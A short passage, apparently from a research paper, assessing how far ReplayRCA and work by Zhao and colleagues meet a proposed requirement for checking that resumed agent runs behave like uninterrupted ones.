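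ReplayRCA, which is not among the eight, meets part of this requirement. Its byte-for-byte check shows that the environment is the same up to the branch, but does not test whether resumed agents behave like agents in uninterrupted runs. Zhao and colleagues' comparison of predicted and live harm is closer to the proposed test for rates, but it covers only the totals.
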